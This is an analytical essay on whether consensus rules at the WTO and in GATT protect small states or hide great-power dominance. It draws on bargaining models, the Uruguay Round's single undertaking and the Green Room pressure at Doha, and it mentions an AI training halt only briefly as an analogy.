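# Whether Consensus Rules Protect Small States or Disguise Great-Power Dominance

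## What consensus means and what a veto is worth

Consensus is a way for states to decide without voting. A chair puts a proposal to the meeting, which adopts it unless a member present formally objects. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets and oversees trade rules for its 166 members, decides this way. So do the military alliance NATO, the United Nations climate conferences and the Conference on Disarmament, where governments negotiate on nuclear weapons.

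Because any member can object, consensus seems to give Samoa the same power as the United States. People who study or work in these bodies disagree about whether it does. Some say consensus protects small states, since nobody can impose a decision on them. Others say it disguises the dominance of large states, which draft the proposals and pressure weaker members into not objecting. The disagreement also bears on the idea of an international halt to training the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. If lifting such a halt required consensus, every member would formally hold a veto, but it is far from obvious how many could use it.

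### The rule in the WTO treaty

Under Article IX:1 of the 1994 *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, WTO members continue the practice of consensus they followed under the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Ehlermann and Ehring (2005), in *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization*, point out that the GATT did not contain the word "consensus". It provided for votes, but governments relied on them less over the decades. The drafters of 1994 therefore had to define the practice. Their footnote to Article IX:1 says that a proposal has consensus unless a member "present at the meeting when the decision is taken" formally objects.

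Unanimity is stricter than consensus because every member must actively agree, by vote or by ratification, so a member can defeat a proposal by doing nothing. If 120 members favour a proposal, 30 stay silent and 16 are away, the proposal passes by consensus but fails under a unanimity rule. The WTO treaty contains both rules. Under Article X:2, an amendment to Article IX, which contains the consensus rule, takes effect only when all members have accepted it, so the rule is very hard to abolish. Reformers can still try to change the rules of procedure, but these cannot alter the standard in the footnote, according to the South Centre's *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (2026).

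If members cannot reach consensus, Article IX:1 of the treaty directs them to vote, with one vote each. A simple majority of the votes cast settles most questions, but waiving an obligation takes three quarters of all members and admitting a new member takes two thirds. In practice, members almost never vote. Wolfe and Ungphakorn (2025), in *On the Rocks*, count a single occasion, in 1995, when members voted to admit Ecuador and soon concluded that they had misread the rules. Ehlermann and Ehring add that members also held a postal ballot on some waivers that year, after reaching consensus on the contents, and that members returned few ballots on Ecuador, and returned them late.

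### Silence, absence and the empty chair

A delegate who dislikes a proposal and says nothing has consented to it. The Hinrich Foundation's *How does the WTO's consensus-based decision-making process work?* explains that consensus requires no active endorsement, only the absence of a formal objection. This makes agreement easier to reach than a vote with a high threshold, because indifferent or reluctant members need not be won over. But the record of a meeting cannot show whether a silent member was content, indifferent or afraid to object.

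Only members "present at the meeting" can object, so a state with no delegate there has no veto, and its absence has the same effect as silence. A formal vote requires a majority of members to attend, currently 84 of 166, but Ehlermann and Ehring report that the WTO does not apply this requirement when it decides by consensus. Forty delegations could therefore, in principle, adopt a decision for all 166 members.

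Some governments are regularly absent from WTO meetings because they have no permanent mission in Geneva. The WTO runs an annual briefing, Geneva Week, for members and observers without one, and close to 20 people from ten countries attended in June 2024, according to the WTO's *Geneva Week invites participants to delve into recent developments in international trade* (2024). The figure includes observers and counts only those who attended, so it is only a rough guide to how many members lack a mission. A government without a mission can fly someone in for an important meeting, or it can ask a friendly delegation to object on its behalf, in which case it depends on that delegation's veto rather than its own.

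A formal veto is the legal right to stop a decision by objecting, and every WTO member has it when its delegate is present at the meeting. A state has an effective veto only if it can object, can keep objecting when other governments press it to stop, and the others cannot go ahead without it.

### Two views and what they predict

In May 2024 two large groups of WTO members, the African Group and the African, Caribbean and Pacific (ACP) Group, submitted a paper defending consensus. They called the principle non-negotiable and argued that it protects "especially the smallest, poorest and most vulnerable Members" from "the vagaries of power dynamics" (Van den Bossche 2025, *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making*). Van den Bossche, who once chaired the WTO's appeals body, agrees that consensus gives members of every size an equal voice, "at least in theory".

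By contrast, the campaign group Focus on the Global South says in the preface to its *Power Politics in the WTO* (2003) that the big trading powers first reach a consensus among themselves and then impose it on the rest. Steinberg's *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002) gives this view academic support, calling WTO consensus "organized hypocrisy", a lasting gap between the professed equality of states and a practice that follows power. Wolfe and Ungphakorn, a political scientist and a former WTO staff member, prefer consensus to voting but think the African and ACP groups are naive to believe that it protects the smallest states.

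The dispute over consensus is partly about which alternative to compare it with. Developing countries form a majority of the WTO, and with one vote each they could outvote the rich. In November 2020, after a proposal to waive intellectual-property obligations during the COVID-19 pandemic had stalled, a group of academics and activists wrote an open letter urging members to remember that three quarters of them could pass it. They saw consensus as the device that let a rich minority get its way. Wolfe and Ungphakorn, who quote the letter, doubt that voting offers small states much. They argue that the United States would not comply with a rule that Congress would not pass, and that the European Union and China would also ignore rules they opposed. The system would then unravel, leaving small states in control of an organisation that the large ones ignored.

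The two views can be tested because they imply different outcomes. If consensus protects small states, some of them should block decisions alone, without backing down or suffering serious consequences afterwards, and win better terms than they would have without the right to object. If consensus disguises dominance, small states should rarely block decisions. Those that begin to object should yield under pressure and receive less than large states from the agreements that follow.

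Counting objections will not settle whether consensus rules protect small states. Negotiators who expect a small state to object may change the text in advance, so that it gets what it wanted without speaking up. The minutes would look the same if the state had stayed silent because of a threat. It is more useful to examine what happened to the states that did object and what terms the silent ones got. A small state's objection also proves little when a large state objects too, since the large state's objection would have been enough.

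### Why equal votes need not bring equal results

On paper, all members have exactly equal power, and this can be calculated. In 1954 the game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a measure of voting power that is still standard. It considers every possible order in which members could join a coalition. In each order, the pivotal member is the one whose joining makes the coalition able to decide. A member's power is the share of orders in which it is pivotal. Under unanimity, the last member to join is always pivotal. Each of 166 members comes last in 1/166 of the orders, so each holds 1/166 of the power, or about 0.6 per cent.

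If all members attend and are ready to speak up, the figure is the same under consensus. If only 100 attend, each of them has 1/100 and the absent members have nothing.

The index is a poor guide to results. It gives every member 1/166 under consensus, but also under simple majority voting with one vote each, where no member can block a decision alone. The calculation leaves out how much each state wants the decision and what that state can do if the talks fail.

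A bargaining model brings these things in. The best known is the one that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. Suppose that a large state and a small state can create a gain of 100 by agreeing, and that either can refuse. Let *d*<sub>L</sub> and *d*<sub>S</sub> stand for what the large and the small state get without an agreement, and *x*<sub>L</sub> and *x*<sub>S</sub> for what they get with one. Nash started from a few general conditions, among them that the parties waste nothing and that parties in identical positions get identical shares. He proved that only one division meets them all, the one that makes this product as large as possible:

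(*x*<sub>L</sub> − *d*<sub>L</sub>) × (*x*<sub>S</sub> − *d*<sub>S</sub>), where *x*<sub>L</sub> + *x*<sub>S</sub> = 100

Each bracket holds the improvement that one state gets from agreeing. The two improvements always add up to the same surplus, 100 − *d*<sub>L</sub> − *d*<sub>S</sub>, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are equal. So each state receives what it would have had anyway, plus half the surplus:

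*x*<sub>L</sub> = *d*<sub>L</sub> + ½(100 − *d*<sub>L</sub> − *d*<sub>S</sub>)

*x*<sub>S</sub> = *d*<sub>S</sub> + ½(100 − *d*<sub>L</sub> − *d*<sub>S</sub>)

A state's outside option is what it can obtain without the agreement, by leaving or by dealing with other partners. The table shows how the division changes as the large state's outside option improves and the small state's gets worse.

| If there is no agreement | Large state gets alone | Small state gets alone | Surplus | Large state's result | Small state's result |
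|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has an outside option | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| The large state can get 60 alone | 60 | 0 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| It can also leave the small state 20 worse off | 60 | −20 | 60 | 90 | 10 |
| It can leave the small state 60 worse off | 60 | −60 | 100 | 110 | −10 |

In the last row, the large state ends up with more than the whole gain. The extra 10 comes from the small state, which may, for instance, take on obligations that outweigh what the agreement brings it. It signs because it would lose 60 by refusing. The small state has consented to a loss without anyone breaking a rule or overriding an objection.

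The small state's veto still has some value here, because in every row it secures half the surplus for that state, which is 50 in the last row. The state's starting point changes from row to row. A government that threatens to cut aid or withdraw a trade preference if a small state keeps objecting is lowering *d*<sub>S</sub> in the formula.

The model may overstate what threats can do. It assumes that once talks fail, both states receive their no-agreement payoffs, whether or not the large state would choose that outcome. In models where the two sides take turns making offers and the large state must choose to walk out, an offer of 60 is enough to keep it at the table, because walking out would also bring it 60. The small state keeps 40. A threat to do the small state further harm by leaving doesn't change this split, because the large state would gain nothing by carrying it out. A threat's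 effect depends on whether the other side has reason to believe it, and a state that has already started to leave is easier to believe than one that only talks about leaving.

### A veto is worth what the default makes it worth

A veto lets a member block a change but not obtain one. Every supporter of the COVID-19 waiver in 2020 had a formal veto, but it did not help them, because the existing obligations stayed in force unless members agreed to waive them. Ehlermann and Ehring argue that consensus protects a member's vital interests when a new decision threatens them, but makes it extremely difficult to get a decision that those interests require.

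The value of a veto therefore depends on what happens if the body decides nothing. At the WTO, the present rules usually continue, so a veto is worth more to a state that is comfortable with them than to one that suffers under them, whatever their sizes. A state that wants change can partly get round this by blocking something that others want and offering to stop in exchange for something else. India did this in 2014, when it held up a text on customs procedures to which it had no objection and won a revised deal on food stockpiling. The method works only for a state that can hold out until the others make a concession.

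A different default can reverse the effect of an objection. Under the GATT, a state that lost a trade dispute could veto the adoption of the ruling against it. Since 1995, members have adopted rulings unless there is a consensus not to, a procedure called negative consensus. One member can now secure adoption by objecting to a ruling's rejection, and the winner normally will. This was an improvement for a small state with a good case against a large one, at least while the appeals system worked.

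### Keeping up an objection

Ehlermann and Ehring grant that in theory any single member can block any decision, but they argue that members are not equally able to sustain a veto. A member that objects alone finds itself isolated and under pressure, and "arguably only robust, big Members" can bear this for long. Negotiators therefore give more weight in their drafts to members that are unlikely to drop an objection, and these tend to be the larger members and those more important in trade. Ehlermann and Ehring conclude that consensus is in part a substitute for weighted voting, the system the International Monetary Fund uses, in which larger economies have more votes.

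The two lawyers base this on how negotiations tend to work, and they hedge it accordingly. They do not count how often small members objected or how long they held out. Their account fits the bargaining example, in which two states with the same right to refuse gained very different amounts. Twenty years later, Wolfe and Ungphakorn similarly observe that large countries can block alone, while small ones usually object in groups. They also suspect that having to justify a veto in public would scare a small country, but not India or the United States.

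Even a sustained objection may not stop the other members, depending largely on how hard it is for them to go around it. Members that want a plurilateral agreement, one among only some of them, can add it to the WTO treaty "exclusively by consensus" under Article X:9. They can sign the same agreement outside the WTO, but then, as Ehlermann and Ehring explain, they would have to extend its advantages to all other members under the treaty's rule against discrimination. That obligation gives the objector some leverage, which shrinks when the others have an easier route. In December 2021 a group that now numbers about seventy members agreed rules on the domestic regulation of services, and most of them have since written the rules into their own national lists of commitments, which did not require consensus among all WTO members. India and South Africa resisted, and Wolfe and Ungphakorn report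 that this delayed the scheme without stopping it.

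## The Uruguay Round: how consensus produced unequal terms

The WTO came out of the Uruguay Round, trade negotiations that ran from 1986 to 1994. The participating governments worked by consensus, yet developing countries finished the round with obligations under several agreements that most of them had earlier refused to accept. Richard Steinberg, a law professor who had previously worked as a lawyer for the United States Trade Representative, tried to explain in his 2002 article how a rule that lets anyone object could lead to such results.

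### Bargaining by law and bargaining by power

Steinberg distinguishes two ways governments reach consensus. In law-based bargaining, the equal right to object shapes the result. The outcome is Pareto-improving (at least one party gains and none loses), and the parties share the benefits roughly evenly. In power-based bargaining, states use leverage from outside the rules, such as the size of their markets, threats and the possibility of leaving. The resulting consensus is lopsided and may leave some states worse off than before.

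A government can normally block a proposal that would harm it and keep the existing rules. It may still consent to a loss if objecting would bring a penalty, such as a cut in aid, or if keeping the existing rules is no longer an option. The United States and Europe removed that option in the Uruguay Round.

Steinberg says that power "invisibly" weights the process. At the International Monetary Fund, anyone can look up a member's share of the votes, and members must negotiate to change it. The GATT had no written weights, so its minutes showed members as equals whether or not some had more influence. Informal weights can also shift as economies grow or shrink, without any change in the rules.

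*The Decline of Global Trade Negotiations* (Steinberg, 2009) traces this shift through each economy's share of the GATT members' combined output. In the early years the United States accounted for about 65 per cent and the United Kingdom for another 10. American officials drafted the agreement, though they let Britain keep its colonial trade preferences. By 1973 the American share had fallen below 40 per cent, while that of the European Community (EC), the forerunner of the European Union, had passed 20 per cent. The EC had also built the institutions it needed to negotiate as a bloc. The United States and the EC began to consult each other regularly and shared the leadership that the United States had previously held alone.

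Economic output is only a rough measure of bargaining power. Steinberg ties power to the market a government can open or close and to its willingness to threaten closure. A government that dislikes making threats may get less than the size of its large economy suggests.

### Opening a round and closing it

Steinberg's main conclusion is that governments launched trade rounds through law-based bargaining but closed them through power-based bargaining. The close matters more because it produces hard law, meaning precise and binding obligations. At the launch, a government agrees only to discuss a list of subjects, so it can press for its own subjects to be included and still refuse everything later. At the close, it faces actual tariff cuts and rules.

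The start of the Tokyo Round (1973–1979) suggests that the contrast is a matter of degree. GATT (1985) recounts in a note on earlier rounds that in February 1972 the United States issued separate joint declarations with the European Economic Community and Japan, promising to support new negotiations and inviting other countries to join. In November the United States suggested a preparatory committee, and the chairman concluded that there was a consensus for one. The members agreed to the launch by consensus, but three of the largest economies had taken the initiative nine months earlier. This is compatible with Steinberg's account, since he also finds that the United States and the EC dominated agenda-setting.

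*Coalitions in the Uruguay Round* (1988), a working paper written two years into the talks, found that coalitions involving developing countries had so far mostly shaped the agenda and made joint proposals. They had done less trading of concessions, which is how governments settle the final terms.

### Who writes the text

Members could reject a text under the GATT, but a few governments controlled the agenda, deciding which proposals members saw and when. According to Steinberg, from the 1970s the United States and the EC would first consult each other, then often bring in Canada and Japan, with whom they formed the "Quad". The four frequently presented their decisions to the other members as a fait accompli. Invitation-only "Green Room" meetings, already an established practice under the GATT, involved more governments than the Quad but fewer than the full membership.

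Each step leaves less to decide. Two governments starting without a draft can consider any solution. Canada and Japan, joining next, would find a draft in which one side had already made a concession elsewhere to get each clause. By the time a small delegation sees the text, reopening a single clause could upset a bargain among the largest markets. The delegation can still reject the whole text, but it has little chance of improving it.

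The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published a model in 1978 that shows how much the drafter of a proposal can gain. They devised it for votes on public spending, but it also fits a trade negotiation. In an invented example, the possible agreements lie on a scale from 0 to 10, where higher numbers mean heavier obligations for developing countries. The present rules stand at 1, a small state would most like 3, and the drafters would most like 8.

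The small state judges a text by its distance from 3. The present rules, at 1, are two steps away, so it will accept anything up to 5, which is equally far. Drafters who know this will propose 5. The small state consents but is no better off, and the drafters take the whole gain. If the small state had written the proposal, it would have chosen 3, and the drafters would have accepted because they prefer 3 to 1. Both sides have the same right to object in each case, so the difference between 3 and 5 comes entirely from who writes the proposal.

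Real drafters seldom know how far another government will go. If they propose 6 to a state that will go no further than 5, the state objects and the present rules remain.

### The exit from the old GATT

For most of the GATT's history, developing countries could keep their own trade barriers and still benefit from large countries' tariff cuts, and most did. The agreement's most-favoured-nation (MFN) rule required each member to give all other members the lowest tariffs it gave to any of them. Large countries exchanged tariff cuts with one another and, Steinberg writes, were not very interested in access to smaller markets.

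In the 1970s and 1980s, industries in rich countries began to demand rules on services, intellectual property and technical standards, and groups in the United States wanted all countries to make concessions in return for market access. Under the GATT, their governments could not impose such rules on a member that refused them. Article XXX allowed the most basic provisions to change only if every member accepted, and other amendments applied only to the members that accepted them. The Tokyo Round had produced optional codes, but most developing countries had not joined them.

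According to Steinberg, American and EC negotiators settled in 1991 on a plan they at first called "the power play". They would withdraw from the original agreement, GATT 1947, which would end their MFN commitments to its other members. They would then sign GATT 1994, a legally distinct agreement with the same substance. Under it, they would owe MFN treatment only to countries that accepted all of the WTO's multilateral agreements.

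*The Role of Consensus in GATT/WTO Decision-making* (Footer 1997) describes GATT 1994 as the text of GATT 1947 with its amendments and decisions, plus six understandings and a protocol of new tariff schedules. For a developing country, the important change was in who owed market access to whom, and on what condition.

Diplomats called the package the single undertaking, and each country had to accept or refuse it as a whole. This largely ended the practice of choosing which agreements to join. Except for a few plurilateral agreements, the package binds every WTO member.

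Developing countries could not veto the manoeuvre, because a state does not need other members' consent to leave a treaty. If they had all refused the package, they could have kept GATT 1947 among themselves, but without the two largest markets. By Steinberg's figures, the United States and the EC produced very roughly 60 per cent of the members' output in 1973. A veto could still preserve the old rules, but those rules had been valuable mostly because they bound the United States and the EC.

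On the invented scale, suppose that losing guaranteed access to both markets would hurt the small state as much as a text six steps from its ideal. That loss is now its fallback, instead of the old rules at 1. It will accept anything up to 9, so the drafters can get the 8 they wanted. At 8 the small state is five steps from its ideal, compared with two under the old rules. It is worse off than before the round began, but still better off signing than refusing. A consensus outcome can therefore fail to be Pareto-improving, as Steinberg says it may.

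This threat to leave was more credible than most. The United States and the EC would go on trading with each other on the same terms, so they had little to lose by leaving. They would give up guaranteed access to the markets of countries that stayed out, but many of those markets were small and had never opened very far. They were also taking concrete steps towards a new agreement, so the threat was more than a bargaining position.

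If all developing countries had refused together to join, American and European exporters would have lost legal guarantees in all those markets at once, and their governments might have offered better terms. But each country had a reason to join on its own. The first textile exporter to do so would keep its guaranteed access while its competitors lost theirs. Steinberg notes that developing countries often failed to hold a common position in the Uruguay Round, partly because they took up issues one at a time, which made it easy to win over a single member of a coalition with a concession.

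Steinberg speaks of a threat to close markets, but the United States and the EC could have withdrawn their legal guarantees and still admitted goods from countries outside the WTO, or offered those countries separate deals. The only certain loss for those countries would have been protection against a later change of policy. The value of that protection depended on how much they sold to the two markets and how far they trusted the two governments.

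### Estimating who gained

One could test the argument by calculating which countries gained from the round and by how much, but the answer depends on what the outcome is compared with. On the scale above, the final text leaves the small state one step better off than exclusion and three steps worse off than the old GATT. A government that tells its voters joining was beneficial and a critic who says the round harmed the country can therefore both be right.

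Economists usually estimate the effect of a trade round by comparing a world with its tariff cuts to a world without them. Glenn Harrison, Thomas Rutherford and David Tarr built a model of this kind in *Quantifying the Uruguay Round* (1996), which Steinberg cites. Such models use the old trading system as the baseline, which is the right comparison for judging whether the round made a country worse off. They are less suited to assessing the agreements that developing countries had resisted, because they do not normally count what a country pays for newly patented medicines or what it costs to build the customs offices and laboratories that other agreements require. J. Michael Finger and Philip Schuler examined the burden of implementing the commitments in a 1999 World Bank paper.

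Estimates in dollars can also make results look more unequal than they are. A gain of $10 billion is 0.1 per cent of a $10 trillion economy, while a gain of $100 million is 1 per cent of a $10 billion economy. Much of a country's benefit in these models comes from its own tariff cuts, which make imports cheaper for its consumers and firms, so a country may gain little because it chose to keep its tariffs high.

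Unequal gains are therefore weak evidence of coercion. The change in obligations is better evidence for Steinberg's argument. Before the round, developing countries could decline an agreement and keep their access to rich markets. The round ended that option, although they had never voted to give it up.

### Why powerful states kept the rule

Steinberg argues that even if the United States and the EC could get their way, they had a reason to keep a rule that gave Fiji the same right to object. Consensus gives drafters information they need, because governments have an incentive to say what they will accept when any member's objection could stop the text. Under weighted voting, a small country that was sure to be outvoted might not bother to explain its position. The drafters would then learn about its difficulties only when it failed to ratify the agreement or carry it out.

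Governments also have a reason to exaggerate their objections. But if objecting brings pressure and isolation, a government will probably drop its minor complaints and keep up only those that matter most, so the drafters can concentrate on these. If this extension of the argument is right, pressure makes the information more reliable, at least until small states become too frightened to object at all.

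A second reason is legitimacy, because governments find it easier to defend an obligation at home if they agreed to it than if they were outvoted. Gould (2016) quotes the trade scholar Jones, who warns that a move away from consensus might make the WTO more efficient but could jeopardise its legitimacy, "one of the WTO's greatest assets". If so, powerful states also benefit from consensus, because they want other countries to obey the rules without constant threats.

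The alternatives to consensus were also unattractive to powerful states. Patterson and Patterson (1994), in *The Road from GATT to MTO*, point out that Article XXV of the GATT gave each member one vote. Majority voting would therefore have favoured developing countries as their numbers grew. Weighted voting would have suited the large economies better, but they would have had to persuade the other members to formally accept a lower status. Members had instead decided by consensus since 1959, which spared the large economies both problems.

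In the earlier *Institutional Implications of WTO Accession for China*, Steinberg (1998) argues more generally that powerful states withdraw support from an institution when its rules do not lead to outcomes they favour. His examples are the League of Nations and the International Trade Organization, which governments planned after the Second World War but never set up. On this view, consensus lasted in the GATT because it did not seriously obstruct the strongest members. The claim is hard to disprove, because a rule's survival can be taken as evidence that it serves the powerful, and its collapse as evidence that it had stopped serving them. It needs independent evidence of what powerful states wanted and got, and the events of 1991 supply some.

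### Organized hypocrisy

Steinberg calls this arrangement "organized hypocrisy", drawing on two older books that he cites. In *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), the Swedish organisation theorist Nils Brunsson argued that organisations cannot satisfy all the demands they face, so they often meet some with words and others with actions, and the two need not match. The political scientist Stephen Krasner took up the idea in *Sovereignty: Organized Hypocrisy* (1999). He argued that states profess that each is sovereign and free from outside interference, yet strong states have repeatedly interfered with weak ones when it suited them. Governments kept appealing to the principle despite these violations.

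When Steinberg applies the term to trade, he means that consensus lets governments honour the principle of equality while accommodating differences in power. He does not claim that diplomats are lying when they speak of equality.

The Uruguay Round is evidence that the consensus rule had an effect, though the word "hypocrisy" may suggest it had none. If consensus had been a formality, the United States and the EC could have imposed the new agreements inside the GATT. Instead they had to plan to leave a treaty they had led for decades. The right to refuse had protected developing countries well enough that the two largest members found it easier to leave than to override it.

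### Did developing countries consent?

A more benign explanation is that developing countries signed to gain market access. The round brought textiles and farm goods more fully under international rules, as many poorer exporters had wanted for years. Several governments, including India's, were also opening their economies in the early 1990s for their own reasons. Some countries that had refused an agreement in the 1970s may have accepted it in 1994 because they had changed their minds.

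They also stood to gain some legal protection. Steinberg explains that a 1974 trade law let the United States impose sanctions on countries whose trade practices it judged unfair, and that it often threatened to do so when a government blocked a GATT dispute. The WTO's dispute system was meant to restrain such threats. Steinberg (1997) notes in an earlier version of his paper on China that a country that retaliated without WTO permission could now face a swift legal challenge. For a small exporter, this could be worth accepting some unwelcome obligations, although it needed the protection only because the United States was making threats.

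These benefits make it difficult to say how many countries signed under pressure. To find out, one would need to know what each government would have done if it could have stayed in GATT 1947 alongside the United States and the EC. The United States and the EC removed that option, which suggests that they expected a good number of countries to take it.

Whether the United States and the EC coerced other countries depends on what those countries were entitled to expect. Keeping new benefits for those who accept new duties is normal bargaining. If the United States and the EC had made only their additional tariff cuts conditional on accepting the whole package, a country that refused would have been no worse off. But they also made countries' existing market access conditional. Their defenders can reply that the GATT allowed any member to withdraw, and that developing countries had long enjoyed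 other members' concessions while offering few of their own. This makes the manoeuvre lawful and perhaps even fair, but a country that refused would still have lost access it already had.

Robert Wolfe's work suggests an institutional reply to Steinberg. If governments ignore rules that their legislatures would not pass, as Wolfe and Ungphakorn expect of the United States, a trade agreement has to satisfy ministries, parliaments and industries in every member country as well as the delegates in Geneva. Market power may secure a signature, but it cannot make a customs service or a patent office work as the text requires. On this view, consensus is a practical way to learn what governments can carry out, and a text that ignores their limits will fail later.

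Steinberg himself provides some support for this, writing that many developing countries lack the administrative capacity to make believable promises about domestic regulation. Power-based bargaining may therefore have produced obligations that were not fully carried out. But the institutional reply does not explain why these countries accepted the obligations. The change in their fallback remains the better explanation for that.

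Lanoszka is more optimistic about formal equality. According to globalautonomy.ca's summary of her argument, the legal equality of WTO members has changed how they compete by increasing developing countries' influence and weakening the richest countries' ability to control the rules. She could be right about the WTO even if Steinberg is right about how it was created. The single undertaking gave developing countries new obligations, but it also gave rich countries a reason to care whether developing countries agreed to the next set.

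### A manoeuvre that is hard to repeat

By 2009, Steinberg was describing developing countries as "effective veto-players" that had blocked a range of American and European proposals. *The Evolution of the Trade Regime* (2006), which he co-wrote with Barton, Goldstein and others, had reached the related conclusion that power politics shaped the system for most of its history, but that in recent years many of its features had not kept up with changes in the underlying interests.

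Steinberg gives a legal reason why the United States and the EC could not use the same exit again. Since the 1990s, both had signed many preferential trade agreements, which give selected partners better terms than other countries get. By 2009, the EC had such agreements with about 40 countries and the United States with 15. These agreements contain their own MFN clauses. If the United States and the EC left the WTO, their partners could rely on those clauses to keep their market access, so they would no longer fear exclusion.

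This explanation covers only part of the membership. The American agreements covered nearly a third of total US trade, but neither India nor Brazil had one with the United States or the EC. For those two countries, a better explanation is that others had come to want access to their markets. The round had encouraged this change by making rich countries seek concessions from everyone. By the time of Steinberg's article, diplomats in Geneva used "the Quad" for a group in which Brazil and India had replaced Canada and Japan.

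## The WTO at Doha and Cancún: pressure and refusal

In November 2001 trade ministers met in Doha, Qatar, to decide whether to start the WTO's first round of trade negotiations. The United States and the European Union (EU) wanted a broad round. Most developing countries were still struggling to carry out the Uruguay Round agreements and wanted to correct them first. They especially opposed talks on investment, competition policy, government procurement and trade facilitation (simpler customs procedures). Diplomats called these four topics the Singapore issues because ministers had first raised them in Singapore in 1996.

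Any member could have stopped the round at Doha, but none did. At the next conference, in Cancún in September 2003, developing countries refused to negotiate on the Singapore issues and the meeting collapsed. The consensus rule was the same both times, so it cannot by itself explain why developing countries gave in at Doha and held out at Cancún.

### How a Green Room works

In a Green Room meeting, a few governments settle a text before the whole membership sees it. The WTO's Director-General or the chair of the negotiation decides whom to invite, with help from the Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff. They choose members that have been vocal on the subject or that they expect to have an interest in it, according to *Decision Making Processes at the WTO* (Madeley, 2003). No written rule governs the choice. The United States, the EU, Japan and Canada usually attend, along with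 several other rich countries and some larger developing ones, such as Brazil and India.

The invited members can agree on a text, but the full membership must still adopt it by consensus. Negotiating in a smaller group is easy to justify, since the 142 members of 2001 could hardly have drafted a declaration together.

Exclusion from informal talks helped to wreck the Seattle conference of 1999, where African, Latin American and Caribbean ministers protested publicly. Charlene Barshefsky, the US trade representative, conceded there that the process had been "a rather exclusionary one". In July 2000 the chair of the General Council, which runs the WTO between ministerial conferences, issued non-binding guidelines. Members should hear about informal consultations in advance and receive a prompt report afterwards, and nobody should assume that one member spoke for others without their agreement.

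Stuart Harbinson, Hong Kong's ambassador, chaired the General Council before Doha and drafted the declaration. His first draft put two options on the Singapore issues in brackets, the usual sign of disagreement. His second, of 27 October 2001, dropped the option of not negotiating, although many members still favoured it. Nigeria protested in writing. Harbinson sent the draft to ministers on his own responsibility, with a covering letter that noted the objections. Opponents of negotiations then had to get words removed from the text. Harbinson later told Focus on the Global South that a chair who sends a draft this way must be fairly sure of a position "that the majority would at least tolerate".

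The decisive Green Room meeting lasted through the night of 13 November, after the conference was due to end and some ministers had flown home. Twenty-three members were represented. Nigeria, Kenya and Tanzania were there as coordinators of the African Group, the ACP states and the least developed countries. Tanzania's minister said these groups had authorised the three to negotiate for them, but other African delegates denied it. Zimbabwe's ambassador, Boniface Chidyausiku, says guards with a list turned him away. His minister pushed his way in but could not speak, because nobody had invited him.

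The other members saw the result the next morning, and it provided for negotiations on all four Singapore issues after the next conference. At a meeting of the African, ACP and least developed countries, South Africa's trade minister called it the best bargain available, while the delegate from Belize demanded to know how the group's position had changed overnight. When all members met, Barbados, Cuba, India, Jamaica and Zimbabwe objected. All five had the same formal veto, but by Chidyausiku's account, the chair adjourned the session, Director-General Mike Moore negotiated with India alone, and the Secretariat told the others that it was too late for amendments.

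The declaration said that the Cancún conference would decide by "explicit consensus" how to negotiate on the Singapore issues. India obtained a statement from the conference chair, Qatar's trade minister, that he understood this to allow any member to prevent the negotiations from starting. Chidyausiku had wanted a binding amendment instead of one official's interpretation. Even so, the statement gave developing countries a much stronger position two years later.

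### Too few people for too many meetings

Much of the exclusion occurs because members lack the staff to attend meetings, even when no one keeps them out. Narlikar (2001), in *WTO Decision-Making and Developing Countries*, points out that consensus assumes the informed presence of every member at every meeting. In 2000, according to Focus on the Global South, 24 members had no permanent presence in Geneva. Developing countries with missions there staffed them with an average of 3.5 people, compared with about 7.5 for developed countries, and the WTO could easily hold 40 to 50 meetings in a week.

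If those 3.5 people did nothing else, each would have to attend 11 to 14 meetings a week. But most also covered the other international organisations in Geneva. Because many meetings take place at the same time, a delegation of two or three must miss some. The figures are old, and an average doesn't show the difference between India's mission and a small island state's.

Short deadlines make the shortage worse. The draft declaration for Cancún came out on 24 August 2003, and members began discussing it the next day, even though it included a highly technical annex on agriculture. At Doha, members received the final text in the morning and adopted it that afternoon. One African delegate blamed the outcome on "sheer fatigue", because large delegations could work in shifts through several nights and his could not.

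Some governments stay away by choice. Deere Birkbeck (2015), in *Systemic Issues for Commonwealth Small States*, explains that small states do most of their trade under preferential arrangements with a few partners, so many decide that following the WTO from Geneva is not worth the cost. She adds that they seldom have the economic studies needed to tell which proposals would hurt them. Delegates who do not know how a clause would affect their country have little reason to risk a dispute by opposing it.

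Developing countries had argued that they lacked the expertise to negotiate on the Singapore issues. At Doha, rich countries met this objection by offering to train the developing countries' officials. Chidyausiku thought he and his colleagues had become "victims of our own argument". But their main worry had been whether the new rules would help their countries develop.

### Threats and inducements at Doha

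Most of the detailed claims about pressure at Doha come from almost thirty interviews with delegates, which Aileen Kwa conducted afterwards for the campaign group Focus on the Global South. Most of the delegates asked to remain anonymous. Some of the claims are much better supported than others.

The best-documented call to a capital was on 13 November, when the British prime minister, Tony Blair, telephoned his Indian counterpart, Atal Behari Vajpayee. The *Hindustan Times* printed their conversation a few weeks later. Blair said he had been told that 142 of 143 countries could sign, and that India was needed. Vajpayee disagreed, saying that other developing countries were also opposed. Blair made no threat, but he was asking Vajpayee to overrule his own minister on the basis of a false report that only India was opposed.

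Two other officials spoke on the record. Richard Bernal, a Jamaican delegate, said during the conference that other governments had approached his government in Geneva and at home. He said they made it feel that refusing a round would hold up the rescue of the world economy and, two months after the attacks of 11 September, show a lack of commitment to fighting terrorism. Chidyausiku said ministers heard that without the new topics they would get neither a declaration on patents and access to medicines nor a waiver for the ACP states.

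The waiver allowed the EU to keep charging lower tariffs on ACP goods than on goods from other developing countries. It protected market access that ACP exporters already had. As in the Uruguay Round, a government that refused might therefore have ended up worse off than before.

There is also some evidence of complaints about individual ambassadors. According to the trade journal *Inside US Trade*, Robert Zoellick, then the US trade representative, told a business audience in January 2002 that Pakistan's ambassador in Geneva "clearly doesn't pay attention to the people" in his capital. He made the remark after Doha, during a dispute over who should lead the new negotiations, so it shows that he used this tactic but not that he used it to launch the round. Focus on the Global South also quotes a letter that Zoellick wrote three days before Doha to the ambassador of a developing country, complaining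 that it had "so consistently, and so vocally" opposed American positions. The group withholds the country's name, so outsiders cannot check the letter. It cites only talk in Geneva for the claim that Egypt recalled its ambassador because of her views, and she had been promoted to junior minister.

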